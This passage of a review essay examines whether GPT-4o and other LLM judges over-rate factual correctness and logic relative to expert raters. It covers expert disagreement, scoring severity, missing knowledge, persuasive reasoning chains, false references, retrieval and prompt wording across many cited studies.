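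The "logic flow" scores from GPT-4o are misleading for a different reason. GPT-4o's prompt has no criterion for logic flow, and the scores in that column match the ones it gave for whether the wording of the final ruling was precise, clear and enforceable. They therefore can't show whether GPT-4o over-rated the logic of the judgments.

| Study and judge | Criterion closest to logic | Criterion closest to factual correctness |
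|---|---|---|
| Karp and colleagues, GPT-4o | Factual analysis: mean of 26.3 out of 30, against the committee's 5.7 | Legal provisions: mean of 28 out of 30, against the committee's 0 |
| M. and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Differential reasoning: approved 97.0% of failures | Diagnostic precision: approved 15.5% of failures |
| Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Logical reasoning: correlation of 0.710 | Legal application: correlation of 0.630 |

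In the Polish exam, GPT-4o over-rated both legal provisions and factual analysis. The gap was larger for legal provisions, but it was still more than 20 points out of 30 for factual analysis, so GPT-4o hardly agreed with the experts on logic. In the medical study, GPT-4o-mini did much better on the final diagnosis than on the reasoning, which is the opposite of the claimed pattern. Differential reasoning is only a rough match for logic, though, because a response can consider too few alternatives without containing an invalid step.

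These results may have more to do with what the judge could look up than with logic and facts. GPT-4o-mini had the correct diagnosis and usually noticed when a response gave a different one. When it judged whether a response had considered the right alternatives, it had no list to check against and approved almost everything. But a reference doesn't always help. On the Polish exam, GPT-4o overlooked errors on points that the reference answers covered.

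There is even less evidence about mechanism. The medical rubric includes the quality of the causal explanation linking the evidence to the diagnosis, but M. and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o-mini passed answers that failed this criterion. Many of the materials science questions are about how one thing causes another, but each answer gets a single label. The closest comparison for GPT-4o is Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues' small study of biological pathways, where GPT-4o disagreed with the biologists partly because it was stricter.

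## The case that expert ratings are an uncertain standard

When GPT-4o and an expert give a rationale different scores, the expert may be wrong, or the two may be applying different standards. Suppose three toxicologists score the paracetamol rationale for factual correctness. Two notice that glycogen is the wrong substance. One of them gives the rationale 1 out of 5, and the other gives it 3 because everything else in it is true. The third overlooks the error and gives it 5. If GPT-4o gives it 4, its score is three points too high compared with the first toxicologist's and one point too low compared with the third's. Researchers who take this position therefore want the experts' scores checked before anyone blames GPT-4o for the gap.

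### How much experts disagree

Experts can disagree widely about questions of cause. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026) had three medical doctors and three experts with doctorates in pharmacy rate 60 scenarios about HIV drugs, their interactions and their side effects. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had written the scenarios, each with a yes-or-no question, an answer and an explanation. GPT-4o was not the judge in this study.

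The experts scored each scenario from 1 (nonsensical or incorrect) to 5 (sound and accurate). Prosperi and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the raters rank the items identically. Six raters who scored at random would get about 0.17, so W is easier to interpret after converting it into the average rank correlation between two raters:

average correlation = (number of raters × W − 1) / (number of raters − 1)

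| Type of question | W (95% interval) | Average correlation between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Associational: is taking both drugs associated with a complication? | 0.54 (0.36–0.69) | 0.45 |
| Interventional: if the patient starts the second drug, will the risk rise? | 0.46 (0.31–0.60) | 0.35 |
| Counterfactual: would the patient have avoided the complication without it? | 0.33 (0.20–0.46) | 0.20 |
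| All questions | 0.44 (0.34–0.52) | 0.33 |

The intervals overlap, so the decline from one question type to the next is uncertain. But even on the associational questions, one expert's scores poorly predicted another's.

The experts' comments on one scenario help to explain why. A patient with a history of muscle disease was taking bictegravir, an HIV drug, and developed a muscle disorder after starting atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The model was asked whether the patient would have avoided the disorder without atorvastatin. It answered no, and five of the six experts scored the answer highly. Some experts correctly noted that bictegravir does not interact with atorvastatin in a way that raises the risk. But atorvastatin can damage muscle by itself, and one expert thought that ignoring this justified a low score. The experts don't seem to have disagreed about either drug, only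 about whether the question was limited to interactions. A low score from an LLM judge would therefore have been reasonable, even though it would have differed from five of the six experts' scores.

More precise criteria don't remove the disagreement. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks, experts wrote yes-or-no criteria, each meant to cover one thing and contain everything needed to grade it. Independent experts who reviewed the criteria agreed 93.9% of the time that they were valid. But when two experts applied the criteria to models' answers on 101 tasks, their Cohen's kappa was 0.589.

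GPT-4.1's average kappa with the same experts was 0.605, o4-mini's was 0.603 and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.535. GPT-4o was not tested. A researcher who had hired only one expert might have blamed GPT-4.1 for every disagreement, although a second expert would have disagreed with the first about as often. These figures don't show that GPT-4.1 was right about the facts, because they combine criteria for accuracy with criteria for things like practical usefulness.

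Expert agreement also varies by task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with one another on 67% of scores for one task and 95% for another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with a human annotator mostly on texts where two other annotators also disagreed with each other.

The choice of human graders can determine whether a judge looks useful. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Each group's average ratings were reliable, so random error by the crowdworkers doesn't explain the difference. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than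 the judge's scores did.

Using several experts gives a better standard than using one. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians judged 79 answers to questions about health records without seeing GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the physicians on 96.2% of the answers (a kappa of 0.911), well above the physicians' agreement with one another. If the researchers had compared GPT-4o-mini with each physician separately, some of the disagreements among the physicians would have looked like GPT-4o-mini's errors.

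### Differences in severity

Experts who notice the same fault can still disagree about how much it matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three certified examiners and 26 LLM judges scored 15 answers to three Thai bar exam questions from 0 to 10, using the same model answers and official grading regulation. Krippendorff's alpha among the examiners was only 0.36, but nearly all of the disagreement came from one question. On the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was 0.75.

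The difficult question was about when a company is bound by its director's actions. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion gets at most 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but there is no rule for a missing citation. One examiner gave the answers without the citation 1 or 2 points, and the other two gave them 6 to 8.

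Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 scored these answers about as the two generous examiners did, and none matched the strict one. A study using only the strict examiner would have found that nearly all the judges over-rated these answers by roughly five points, while one using either of the others would have found little or no over-rating. General leniency probably doesn't explain the judges' scores, which were close to the examiners' on the other ten answers. But the judges' agreement with the majority doesn't show that the majority was right. It may also hide the disagreement among examiners, because a researcher who picks the judge that best matches the examiners' average will tend to pick one that shares the majority's view.

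Experts sometimes grade more generously than a model does. In *MolReasoner*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to grade models' reasoning about molecules. They told GPT-5 in the prompt that human experts "tend to be more lenient and generous" and that it should not hesitate to give good work 4s and 5s. When experts re-scored 30 responses, their scores differed from GPT-5's by an average of 0.38 on a 5-point scale, compared with 0.45 between human graders.

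The agreement is good, but Zhao and colleagues had told the judge which way to adjust its scores, including those for factual correctness. If the experts were generous because they considered small errors unimportant, GPT-5 was right to follow them. But if they had missed errors, the prompt encouraged GPT-5 to excuse errors it might otherwise have penalised.

GPT-4o itself was much harsher than experts on one criterion in *The Illusionist's Prompt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers reworded factual questions to provoke false answers from models, then had GPT-4o and two experts score the responses from 0 to 10. A higher score means more error in the "factual error" column but better logic in the "logic" column:

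| Responses | Factual error: GPT-4o / experts | Logic: GPT-4o / experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original questions | 3.55 / 5.70 | 2.80 / 9.40 |
| Llama 2, reworded questions | 6.80 / 7.80 | 2.75 / 8.60 |
| GPT-4o, original questions | 2.40 / 5.60 | 3.52 / 8.90 |
| GPT-4o, reworded questions | 5.55 / 7.60 | 3.45 / 8.40 |

The experts' logic scores were about five to seven points higher than GPT-4o's. The researchers suggest that language models have stricter standards of coherence, but the prompt could be a simpler explanation. It instructed GPT-4o to treat a response that refuses to answer, or doesn't answer directly, as *more* logical, so a direct answer could get a low score even if it was sensible. The logic score also measures how well a response fits the question, not whether its steps are valid. The gap is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o is strict about logic.

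GPT-4o rated factual error more leniently than the experts in all four rows, even though it had been given the correct answers. That fits the claim that it overrates factual correctness. But the experts chose verbal labels, which the researchers converted into numbers, while GPT-4o gave numbers directly, so the conversion could account for part of the gap.

The scoring scale can also make a judge look lenient. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), human graders could give a proof a 4 or a 5, but the LLM judges could return only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A 6 counted as a pass. Of the 45 proofs that the judges passed and the humans failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. For a proof that was mostly right but incomplete, the nearest scores a judge could return were 1 and 6.

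### When GPT-4 was right and the humans were wrong

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which predates GPT-4o, checked who was right when GPT-4 and human graders disagreed about facts. The test used 100 answers that a Falcon model had written to everyday questions about science, history and similar topics. GPT-4 and crowdworkers each judged whether an answer contained any factual error, and they agreed 61% of the time. GPT-4 found errors in about half of the answers, so guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.22. A kappa that low would normally suggest a poor judge.

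The researchers then carefully checked 30 of the 39 disagreements themselves. GPT-4 was right in 77% of those they checked, with a standard error of 7.8 percentage points. If that rate held for all 39, the crowdworkers would have been wrong in about 30 and GPT-4 in about nine.

The low agreement in this case was clearly mostly the humans' fault, but it is weak evidence about experts, because the crowdworkers had limited time and the questions were on everyday topics. The people who settled the disagreements had also used GPT-4 as the judge in the rest of their paper, so they had a reason to hope it was right. And because they checked only disagreements, they could not find errors that GPT-4 and the crowdworkers both missed.

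### What expert disagreement can't explain

Critics of GPT-4o can accept all this and still reply that expert disagreement explains scatter in the scores much better than it explains a large shift in one direction. If an expert's score for each rationale is typically off by one point at random, the expert's mean over 100 rationales is typically off by only a tenth of a point. Such errors therefore lower agreement on individual rationales but have little effect on the difference between GPT-4o's mean score and the experts'.

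Severity doesn't average out in this way, because a strict expert is strict about every rationale. But researchers can measure it by comparing the experts' means. Suppose three experts have mean scores of 2.2, 2.5 and 2.7 for factual correctness and GPT-4o has a mean of 4.2. Replacing one of these experts with another would change the gap by at most half a point. With only one expert, researchers can't tell whether GPT-4o is lenient or the expert is strict.

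An expert who overlooks a false claim gives too high a score, which makes the judge's over-rating look smaller than it is. Missed errors therefore cannot explain why a judge's scores are higher than the experts'. Expert mistakes could explain the gap only if experts rejected true claims or deducted too much for false ones.

Disagreement among the human raters also can't plausibly explain some gaps, because the gaps are too large or the raters too consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses with an average correlation of 0.967, so variation among them would be unlikely to explain a substantial gap between their ratings and a judge's. In Karp and colleagues' study of the Polish exam, a more generous committee might have deducted fewer points for Claude's non-existent articles of law, but GPT-4o would still have been wrong to accept them.

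The reply is strongest for facts that someone can look up and weaker for mechanism and logic, where experts may disagree about how complete an explanation has to be. The Thai exam also shows that a large shift in one direction can come from a gap in the rubric. Researchers have to examine a false statement itself to find out whether GPT-4o missed it or treated it as minor.

### Settling a disputed score

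A third party can settle many disputes over factual correctness by checking each claim against a source. For the paracetamol rationale, a toxicology textbook would show that the liver does neutralise the by-product but doesn't use glycogen to do so. The textbook can't settle how many points to deduct for that error, so the rubric has to specify it. If GPT-4o marked the glycogen claim as true, it made a factual error, but if it marked the claim as false and still gave the rationale 4 out of 5, the dispute is about how severe the error is.

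Experts seem to agree more when judging smaller pieces of text. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians graded answers to 100 patients' questions, with three grading each answer. The answers came from physicians, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Agreement on correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 for individual sentences. When the researchers combined the sentence ratings, so that one incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect, agreement was still 0.88.

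These figures use Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters choosing at random would use each category equally often. Kappa can be high just because nearly every sentence is correct and the physicians nearly always say so. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that they would agree about the few false sentences, which matter most when judging whether GPT-4o is too lenient.

Rating sentences separately lowered agreement on relevance from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.32. Bologna and colleagues suggest that separate ratings suit only criteria that a grader can check within one piece of text. Logic depends on how the steps fit together, so checking each claim separately probably won't settle disputes about it.

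GPT-4o, the LLM judge in this study, agreed with the physicians on correctness roughly as much as they agreed with one another. But sentence-level instructions improved agreement among the physicians more than they improved GPT-4o's agreement with the physicians.

The physicians took an average of 460 seconds to rate six sentences of an answer, compared with 239 seconds to rate a whole answer. Ratings from three sentences correlated with those from six at above 0.8, so a sample may be enough to estimate a model's average. But it isn't enough to decide whether a particular rationale contains a false claim, because the claim may be in a sentence nobody checked.

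The checker should not know which verdict is GPT-4o's and which is the expert's, and should also check some claims on which the two agreed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a check of this kind for two LLM judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra. From a set of 990 items, human adjudicators re-examined every item that at least one judge had got wrong according to the benchmark's labels, and a sample that both had got right, without seeing the labels. On JudgeBench, the adjudicators sided with GPT-6 in 57 of the 69 disagreements and with JEV in one.

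Another language model is a poor substitute for a human checker because it may make the same mistakes as the judge. In the study on mathematical proofs, GPT-5.5 re-graded 40 disputed proofs and agreed with the LLM judges on 18 of them. The researchers caution that a model's disagreement with a human grade does not by itself make the grade doubtful.

Even a careful check against sources can leave many claims unsettled. Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PertReason*, built a benchmark of questions about how a drug or a genetic change affects the activity of a particular gene. Each reference mechanism is a chain of interactions that a program extracted from databases of biological knowledge and matched to the observed result. A biology expert then audited 160 of these chains against the published literature:

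| Expert's finding | All 160 chains | 80 chains for drugs | 80 chains for genetic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 58.1% | 72.5% | 43.8% |
| Uncertain | 38.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| Unsupported | 3.1% | 5.0% | 1.2% |

Individual links were often better supported than the whole chain. The expert found support for the first or last link, or both, in 91.2% of the chains. The expert checked every link in only 100 chains, and confirmed every necessary link in 42 of those. Evidence from the exact type of cell in the question was available for 26.9% of the chains.

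The audit used only one expert, so it can't show how often two would have agreed. But it shows that a reference mechanism can be plausible and consistent with the observed result without being established. If GPT-4o accepted a different mechanism for one of the uncertain chains, the mismatch with the reference would not show that GPT-4o was wrong. A checker therefore needs three verdicts (true, false and unsettled), and researchers should exclude unsettled claims when calculating how often GPT-4o accepts false ones.

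## Whether a judge can check facts it does not know

A toxicology textbook can settle whether the liver neutralises paracetamol's by-product with glycogen, but GPT-4o usually grades without one and has to rely on what it learned in training. The three positions first differ on how much this matters. Defenders of GPT-4o say that researchers can supply whatever knowledge it lacks, usually by giving it a correct answer. Critics expect it to pass false claims when it doesn't know the truth, and doubt that giving it a correct answer will always prevent this. Those who distrust expert ratings point out that experts have gaps in their knowledge too.

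### Why facts can be harder to check than logic

A reader who has never heard of glycogen can see that the steps of the paracetamol rationale follow from one another, but can't tell from them that glycogen is the wrong substance. A judge without that knowledge still has to return a score, and may base it on how fluent, confident and detailed the text is. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes some judges that rewarded fluent text despite factual errors and some that took an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility.

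GPT-4o seems to be better at judging answers it can work out itself. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked ten judges whether other models' answers were correct, without giving them a reference. A judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. GPT-4o replied "certain" to 6 of the 76 wrong answers (8%) that Qwen3-8B gave to competition maths problems, and to 117 of 384 wrong answers (30%) on short factual questions.

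Some of those 117 answers may be defensible, because another language model marked answers wrong by comparing them with the dataset's references. For example, the reference answer for when Toyota first came to the United States is 1957. Qwen3-8B answered 1958, which could also be right depending on what counts as coming. But a few disputed dates are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 8% and 30%.

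A judge can miss an error even when the text contains everything needed to find it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects solutions and arguments whose errors experts have described. In one test, GPT-4o saw a programming problem, a program, and an argument that reached the right verdict on the program for the wrong reasons. It found the flaw that a human programmer had described in 9.1% of 307 arguments. Other programmers found it in 26.4%, so either the task was hard or the arguments had several flaws, but GPT-4o still did much worse than they did. GPT-4o therefore should not be trusted to check logic just because logic can, in principle, be checked from the text.

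### Missing knowledge

Recchia and colleagues also tested judges on long answers to difficult medical exam questions. GPT-4 had written the answers, and the researchers deliberately chose mostly questions that it had got wrong. They kept 222 questions on which at least one of two clinicians agreed with the official answer. GPT-4's solution was flawed for 160 of these and correct for 62. The judges had no reference and had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it:

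| Judge | Flawed solutions passed | Expert's error identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 snapshot) | 52% | 30% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 5% |
| One clinician | 56% | 34% |

GPT-4o rejected 48% of the flawed solutions but identified the expert's error in only 30%. In more than a third of its correct rejections, it apparently objected to something else. These figures are approximate because a Claude model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Counting only verdicts would have overstated how often GPT-4o identified the expert's error.

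The clinician did about as badly as GPT-4o, which supports those who doubt expert ratings. Clinicians in this project could search the internet and typically spent 29 minutes on a question. But most of them practised in Britain and the exam is American, so differences in medical practice may explain some of the gap.

GPT-4o may have known the facts it needed and failed to use them, as GPT-4 did when it accepted a wrong solution to a maths problem that it could solve when asked separately. o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, may have done better because it reasoned more carefully, not because it knew more medicine. To find out whether a judge lacked a fact or failed to use it, researchers would have to ask it about each disputed fact separately and compare its answer with its verdict on the rationale.

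In the same study, GPT-4o passed fewer flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions (25%) and to problems that apply mathematical and scientific theorems (18%). This looks like the expected pattern, with GPT-4o doing worst in the subject that depends most on facts. But it was also stricter with correct solutions in the other two subjects:

| Subject | Correct solutions passed | Flawed solutions rejected | Average of the two |
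|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 98% | 48% | 73% |
| Graduate-level science | 66% | 75% | 70% |
| Theorems | 71% | 82% | 77% |

On average, GPT-4o distinguished correct from flawed solutions about equally well in all three subjects, but it was far more lenient in medicine. GPT-4 made the medical errors by accident, while in the other two subjects it inserted errors on request and people then reviewed or rewrote them. Because the errors differed in this way, the comparison can't show that missing facts caused the leniency.

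### Errors shared with related models

Models from the same company may learn the same falsehoods because they train on similar data. If GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both learned that glycogen neutralises the by-product, GPT-4o would mark GPT-4's mistake as correct even if someone rewrote it in a different style. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give high scores to errors that its whole model family fails to recognise, but they give no figures for how often this happens.

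The medical solutions should be a good place to find shared errors, since GPT-4 wrote them and the researchers chose mostly questions it had got wrong. GPT-4o passed more flawed solutions than either Claude model, but far fewer than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and o3-mini, also from OpenAI, was one of the two best judges. The company behind the judge therefore does not explain the results alone. A better test would collect flawed solutions to the same questions, some written by GPT-4 and some by an unrelated model, and check whether GPT-4o passed more of GPT-4's.

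Tu and colleagues make this comparison for another judge, DeepSeek-V3.1. When it saw only the answers, it accepted 18% of its own wrong answers to the factual questions, hardly more than GPT-4o did (17%), and 45% of Qwen3-8B's. This is some evidence against a strong effect of shared errors, but DeepSeek-V3.1 answered more questions correctly than Qwen3-8B, so the questions it got wrong were probably harder on average. A judge may be certain less often about hard questions, whoever answered them.

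### Preference for its own style

A judge that prefers its own style would give higher scores to text that resembles its own, even when that text is entirely true. Shared errors would raise scores only where the judge and the author had learned the same falsehood. Kocaman and colleagues' results don't clearly show that GPT-4o prefers its own style, and Chae, Kim and colleagues measured the effect of labels, not style.

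In Tu and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B was no more lenient towards its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them (61.4% accepted) than when it was not told whose they were (61.7%). The writing style was the same both times, so a preference for that style could have raised both figures. Testing GPT-4o for this preference would require having it score the same claims in its own wording and in another model's.

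### Persuasion by the reasoning

A judge may also accept a wrong answer because the reasoning that leads to it is convincing. Tu and colleagues tested this by showing judges the same answers with and without the reasoning chain, the long working-out that a model writes before it answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers to the factual questions that two of the judges accepted. (The paper's own "overconfidence" figures are lower because they are shares of all answers, right and wrong.)

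| Model that wrote the answers | GPT-4o, answer only | GPT-4o, with reasoning | Qwen3-8B, answer only | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 29% | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% | 37% | 51% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 38% | 57% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% | 87% | 23% | 91% |

Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, accepted many more wrong answers whenever it saw the reasoning. The Qwen models' reasoning had little effect on GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from 17% to 87%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 12% to 63%. Mistakes in the answer key can't account for these increases, because the answers and the key were the same with and without the reasoning.

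GPT-4o's increase is probably not due to shared errors or a preference for its own style, since another company's model wrote the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 94% of its own wrong answers when shown its reasoning, only slightly more than GPT-4o did. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning is so plausible and well organised that it misleads every judge. The study included only one such model, so the cause could also be something peculiar to the way DeepSeek-V3.1 writes.

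Showing a judge a model's reasoning can improve the judge's overall accuracy and still make it accept more wrong answers. On school-level maths problems, GPT-4o judged DeepSeek-V3.1's answers correctly 66.4% of the time without the reasoning and 95.0% of the time with it. Accuracy rose because nearly all the answers were correct, and GPT-4o rejected far fewer of them when it saw the reasoning. But it also accepted 16 of the 22 wrong answers with the reasoning, compared with 5 without it.

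In a further experiment, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers had not changed and 44.8% of them were correct. When some or all of the inserted sentences were false, the rate was between 7.8% and 23.4%, and it did not fall steadily as the number of false sentences grew. GPT-4o therefore reacted strongly to a break in the flow of the text and much less consistently to whether the inserted sentences were true.

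This result comes closer than the Polish exam or the medical studies to showing that the way a text reads can change GPT-4o's verdict. However, a careful reader might also distrust reasoning that begins with irrelevant astronomy, so the study doesn't quite test the effect of polished writing. The judges also had to answer without any reasoning of their own, and they judged only the final answer. Researchers who use GPT-4o to grade rationales can't avoid the risk by hiding the reasoning, because GPT-4o needs to see the reasoning to grade it.

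### Giving the judge the correct answer

Supplying the correct answer makes up for much of what a judge doesn't know, at least when it has to grade only a short final answer. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, had GPT-4o grade answers from voice assistants and text models with the correct answer in front of it. They then compared 1,000 of its verdicts with human ones:

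| Type of question | Answers | GPT-4o agreed with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 46 | 100.0% |
| Web research | 490 | 99.2% |
| Science | 70 | 84.3% |
| Factual recall | 394 | 98.2% |

The factual questions ask for something short, such as a name or a date, so GPT-4o mostly had to check whether two short answers matched. Half of the 22 disagreements were on the 70 answers to graduate-level science questions. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for agreement on science runs from about 74% to 91%. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans on 92.9% of the science answers, so a different judge might have done better.

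Lin and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on science to answers that need more interpretation. A judge may need subject knowledge even to compare an answer with a reference. For example, it has to know that "paracetamol" in the reference and "acetaminophen" in the response are the same drug. Two descriptions of a chemical reaction can be much harder to match.

Chance agreement was also high, because the voice assistants got most questions wrong. The researchers don't report whether GPT-4o was too lenient or too strict when it disagreed with the humans. The 98.2% figure shows that GPT-4o can recognise a correct short answer when it has one to compare with. Nobody graded the reasoning, so the figure doesn't show whether GPT-4o would notice a false claim in the explanation.

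### When the reference contradicts what the judge learned

A judge may also disregard the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked 13 judges to grade against them. Each judge saw one response that matched the reference and one that didn't, and was supposed to accept only the match. With the correct references, GPT-4o's verdicts on a set of science questions were right 98.5% of the time. When the researchers swapped in answers taken at random from other questions, the figure fell to 49.8%, about the same as the 50% a judge would score by rejecting every response.

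Plausible false references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1% on the science questions. Across the judges, the worst results came from rejecting responses that matched the false reference. These errors were too strict, not too lenient, so the experiment is not direct evidence that GPT-4o rates factual correctness too highly. In one sense GPT-4o was right to reject these responses, because they were false.

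The opposite case, where the reference is right and GPT-4o is wrong, matters more for over-rating. If GPT-4o had learned that glycogen neutralises the by-product, it might pass that claim even though the reference correctly said glutathione. Lee and colleagues tested a judge on questions it had answered incorrectly. It graded responses once against the correct reference and once against its own wrong answer, and its accuracy was almost the same both times. So a judge that gets a fact wrong may still accept a correction, at least for short answers.

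The judges also followed false references more often on questions about facts that change quickly, which they had probably learned less firmly. Both results suggest that a judge overrides a reference mainly when the reference contradicts something it learned firmly in training. For well-known facts, overriding the reference will usually be right. The risk of a wrong override is greatest for popular misconceptions, which may appear in training data far more often than the truth.

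Changing the prompt helped only partly. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2 points, which put its accuracy well below 50%. It must therefore have accepted some responses that contradicted the reference and rejected some that matched it. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions, so not all of OpenAI's models share this weakness.

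### Checking each claim against a source

A reference answer can leave most of a rationale unchecked. In the paracetamol question, the correct answer and the rationale's answer are both "yes", so comparing them would not reveal the glycogen error. Even a full set of reference steps, like the physicians' in MedThink-Bench, does not cover every claim.

Claim-by-claim checking starts from the rationale instead of the reference. A program or a language model splits the rationale into separate claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. For example, "A large overdose uses up the store" becomes "A large overdose of paracetamol uses up the liver's glycogen". The system then searches a textbook, guideline or database for passages about the claim (retrieval) and gives them to the judge. The judge decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't settle it. A passage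 about glutathione would expose the error in step 2.

Li and colleagues cite a successful example in which clinicians annotated 13,290 statements from accounts of hospital stays. An automated check of each statement against the patient's records agreed with the clinicians 89% of the time. Patient records can establish what happened to a patient, but checking a rationale about how a drug works requires a source on pharmacology.

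Giving a judge the source text can matter more than which judge is used. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges look for errors in text that models had written from source documents. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Their scores were this close in each case even though one judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

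One example shows how a judge can miss an error in a fluent answer. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had found did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

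Retrieval has to find the right passages, though. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of a source was almost as useful for finding errors as the whole source. But a plausible document on the wrong subject raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the original article removed most of the precision gained from the article, probably because a good summary can differ from the reference in many ways. Rationales can also differ, so a textbook passage may be a better basis for checking their facts than one expert's rationale.

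A claim that the source supports can still be false if the source is wrong or out of date. Researchers would still need a grader to read the whole rationale and judge its logic.

Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies, 34 of which used GPT-4o as a judge. Only six of the 134 gave any judge retrieved material. The reviewers knew of no large study that had compared judges with and without retrieval on the same clinical task. It is therefore still unknown how much retrieval would reduce GPT-4o's over-rating of medical facts.

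## How far the rubric changes the scores

Rewording a prompt can greatly change how many false statements GPT-4o reports in the same texts. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) took 200 passages, mostly written by people, from a dataset for training language models and split each into an opening and a continuation. GPT-4o then labelled each continuation as containing no hallucination (a false or invented statement), a possible one or a definite one. With three versions of the prompt, it labelled 39.5%, 7.5% and 1.5% of the continuations as containing definite hallucinations.

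Results like these support GPT-4o's defenders, who can attribute its overly high scores to vague instructions and correct them with a better rubric. Critics reply that GPT-4o will miss some errors with any rubric.

### Three wordings of a factuality prompt

Under the first wording, GPT-4o had to consider whether the continuation followed logically from the opening, and look for inconsistencies and implausible statements. The second wording covered only factual accuracy. GPT-4o had to use its general knowledge and ignore minor problems of logic or coherence, and the prompt included definitions of the three labels. The third wording was also lenient about plausible inventions, which GPT-4o could label "possible" hallucinations, but not "definite" ones unless they contradicted known facts.

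Tan and colleagues gave the same prompts to two other judges, and also had GPT-4o check continuations that a language model had written. The table shows the share labelled "definite":

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o, on model-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and plausibility | 39.5% | 53.0% | 10.8% | 90.5% |
| Factual accuracy only | 7.5% | 31.5% | 0.5% | 71.0% |
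| Factual accuracy, plausible inventions tolerated | 1.5% | 33.0% | 0.5% | 52.0% |

GPT-4o's largest drop on the original text came when the researchers removed logic from the question. Many of the "hallucinations" under the first wording were therefore probably passages that seemed not to follow from the opening, rather than false statements. However, the second wording also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the drop.

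Switching from the second wording to the third makes a large difference if a researcher reports only definite hallucinations, but almost none if they report the average score. "Definite" labels fell from 15 to 3, but "possible" labels rose from 27 to 54, so GPT-4o flagged more continuations in total. When Tan and colleagues use such labels to train a model, they give 1 point for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. On that scale, the average score would be 0.86 with the second wording and 0.85 with the third.

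The choice of judge also mattered. With the second wording, the share labelled definite hallucinations ranged from 0.5% with Llama as the judge to 31.5% with GPT-OSS-120B. Under every wording, GPT-4o gave the "definite" label to far more of the model-written text than of the original text, so rewording changed how often it used the label but did not hide the difference between the two sets.

The prompt's wording affected GPT-4o's labels even when the prompt included the original continuation as a reference. Across five versions of this prompt, the share of model-written continuations labelled "definite" ranged from 44.2% to 94.4%.

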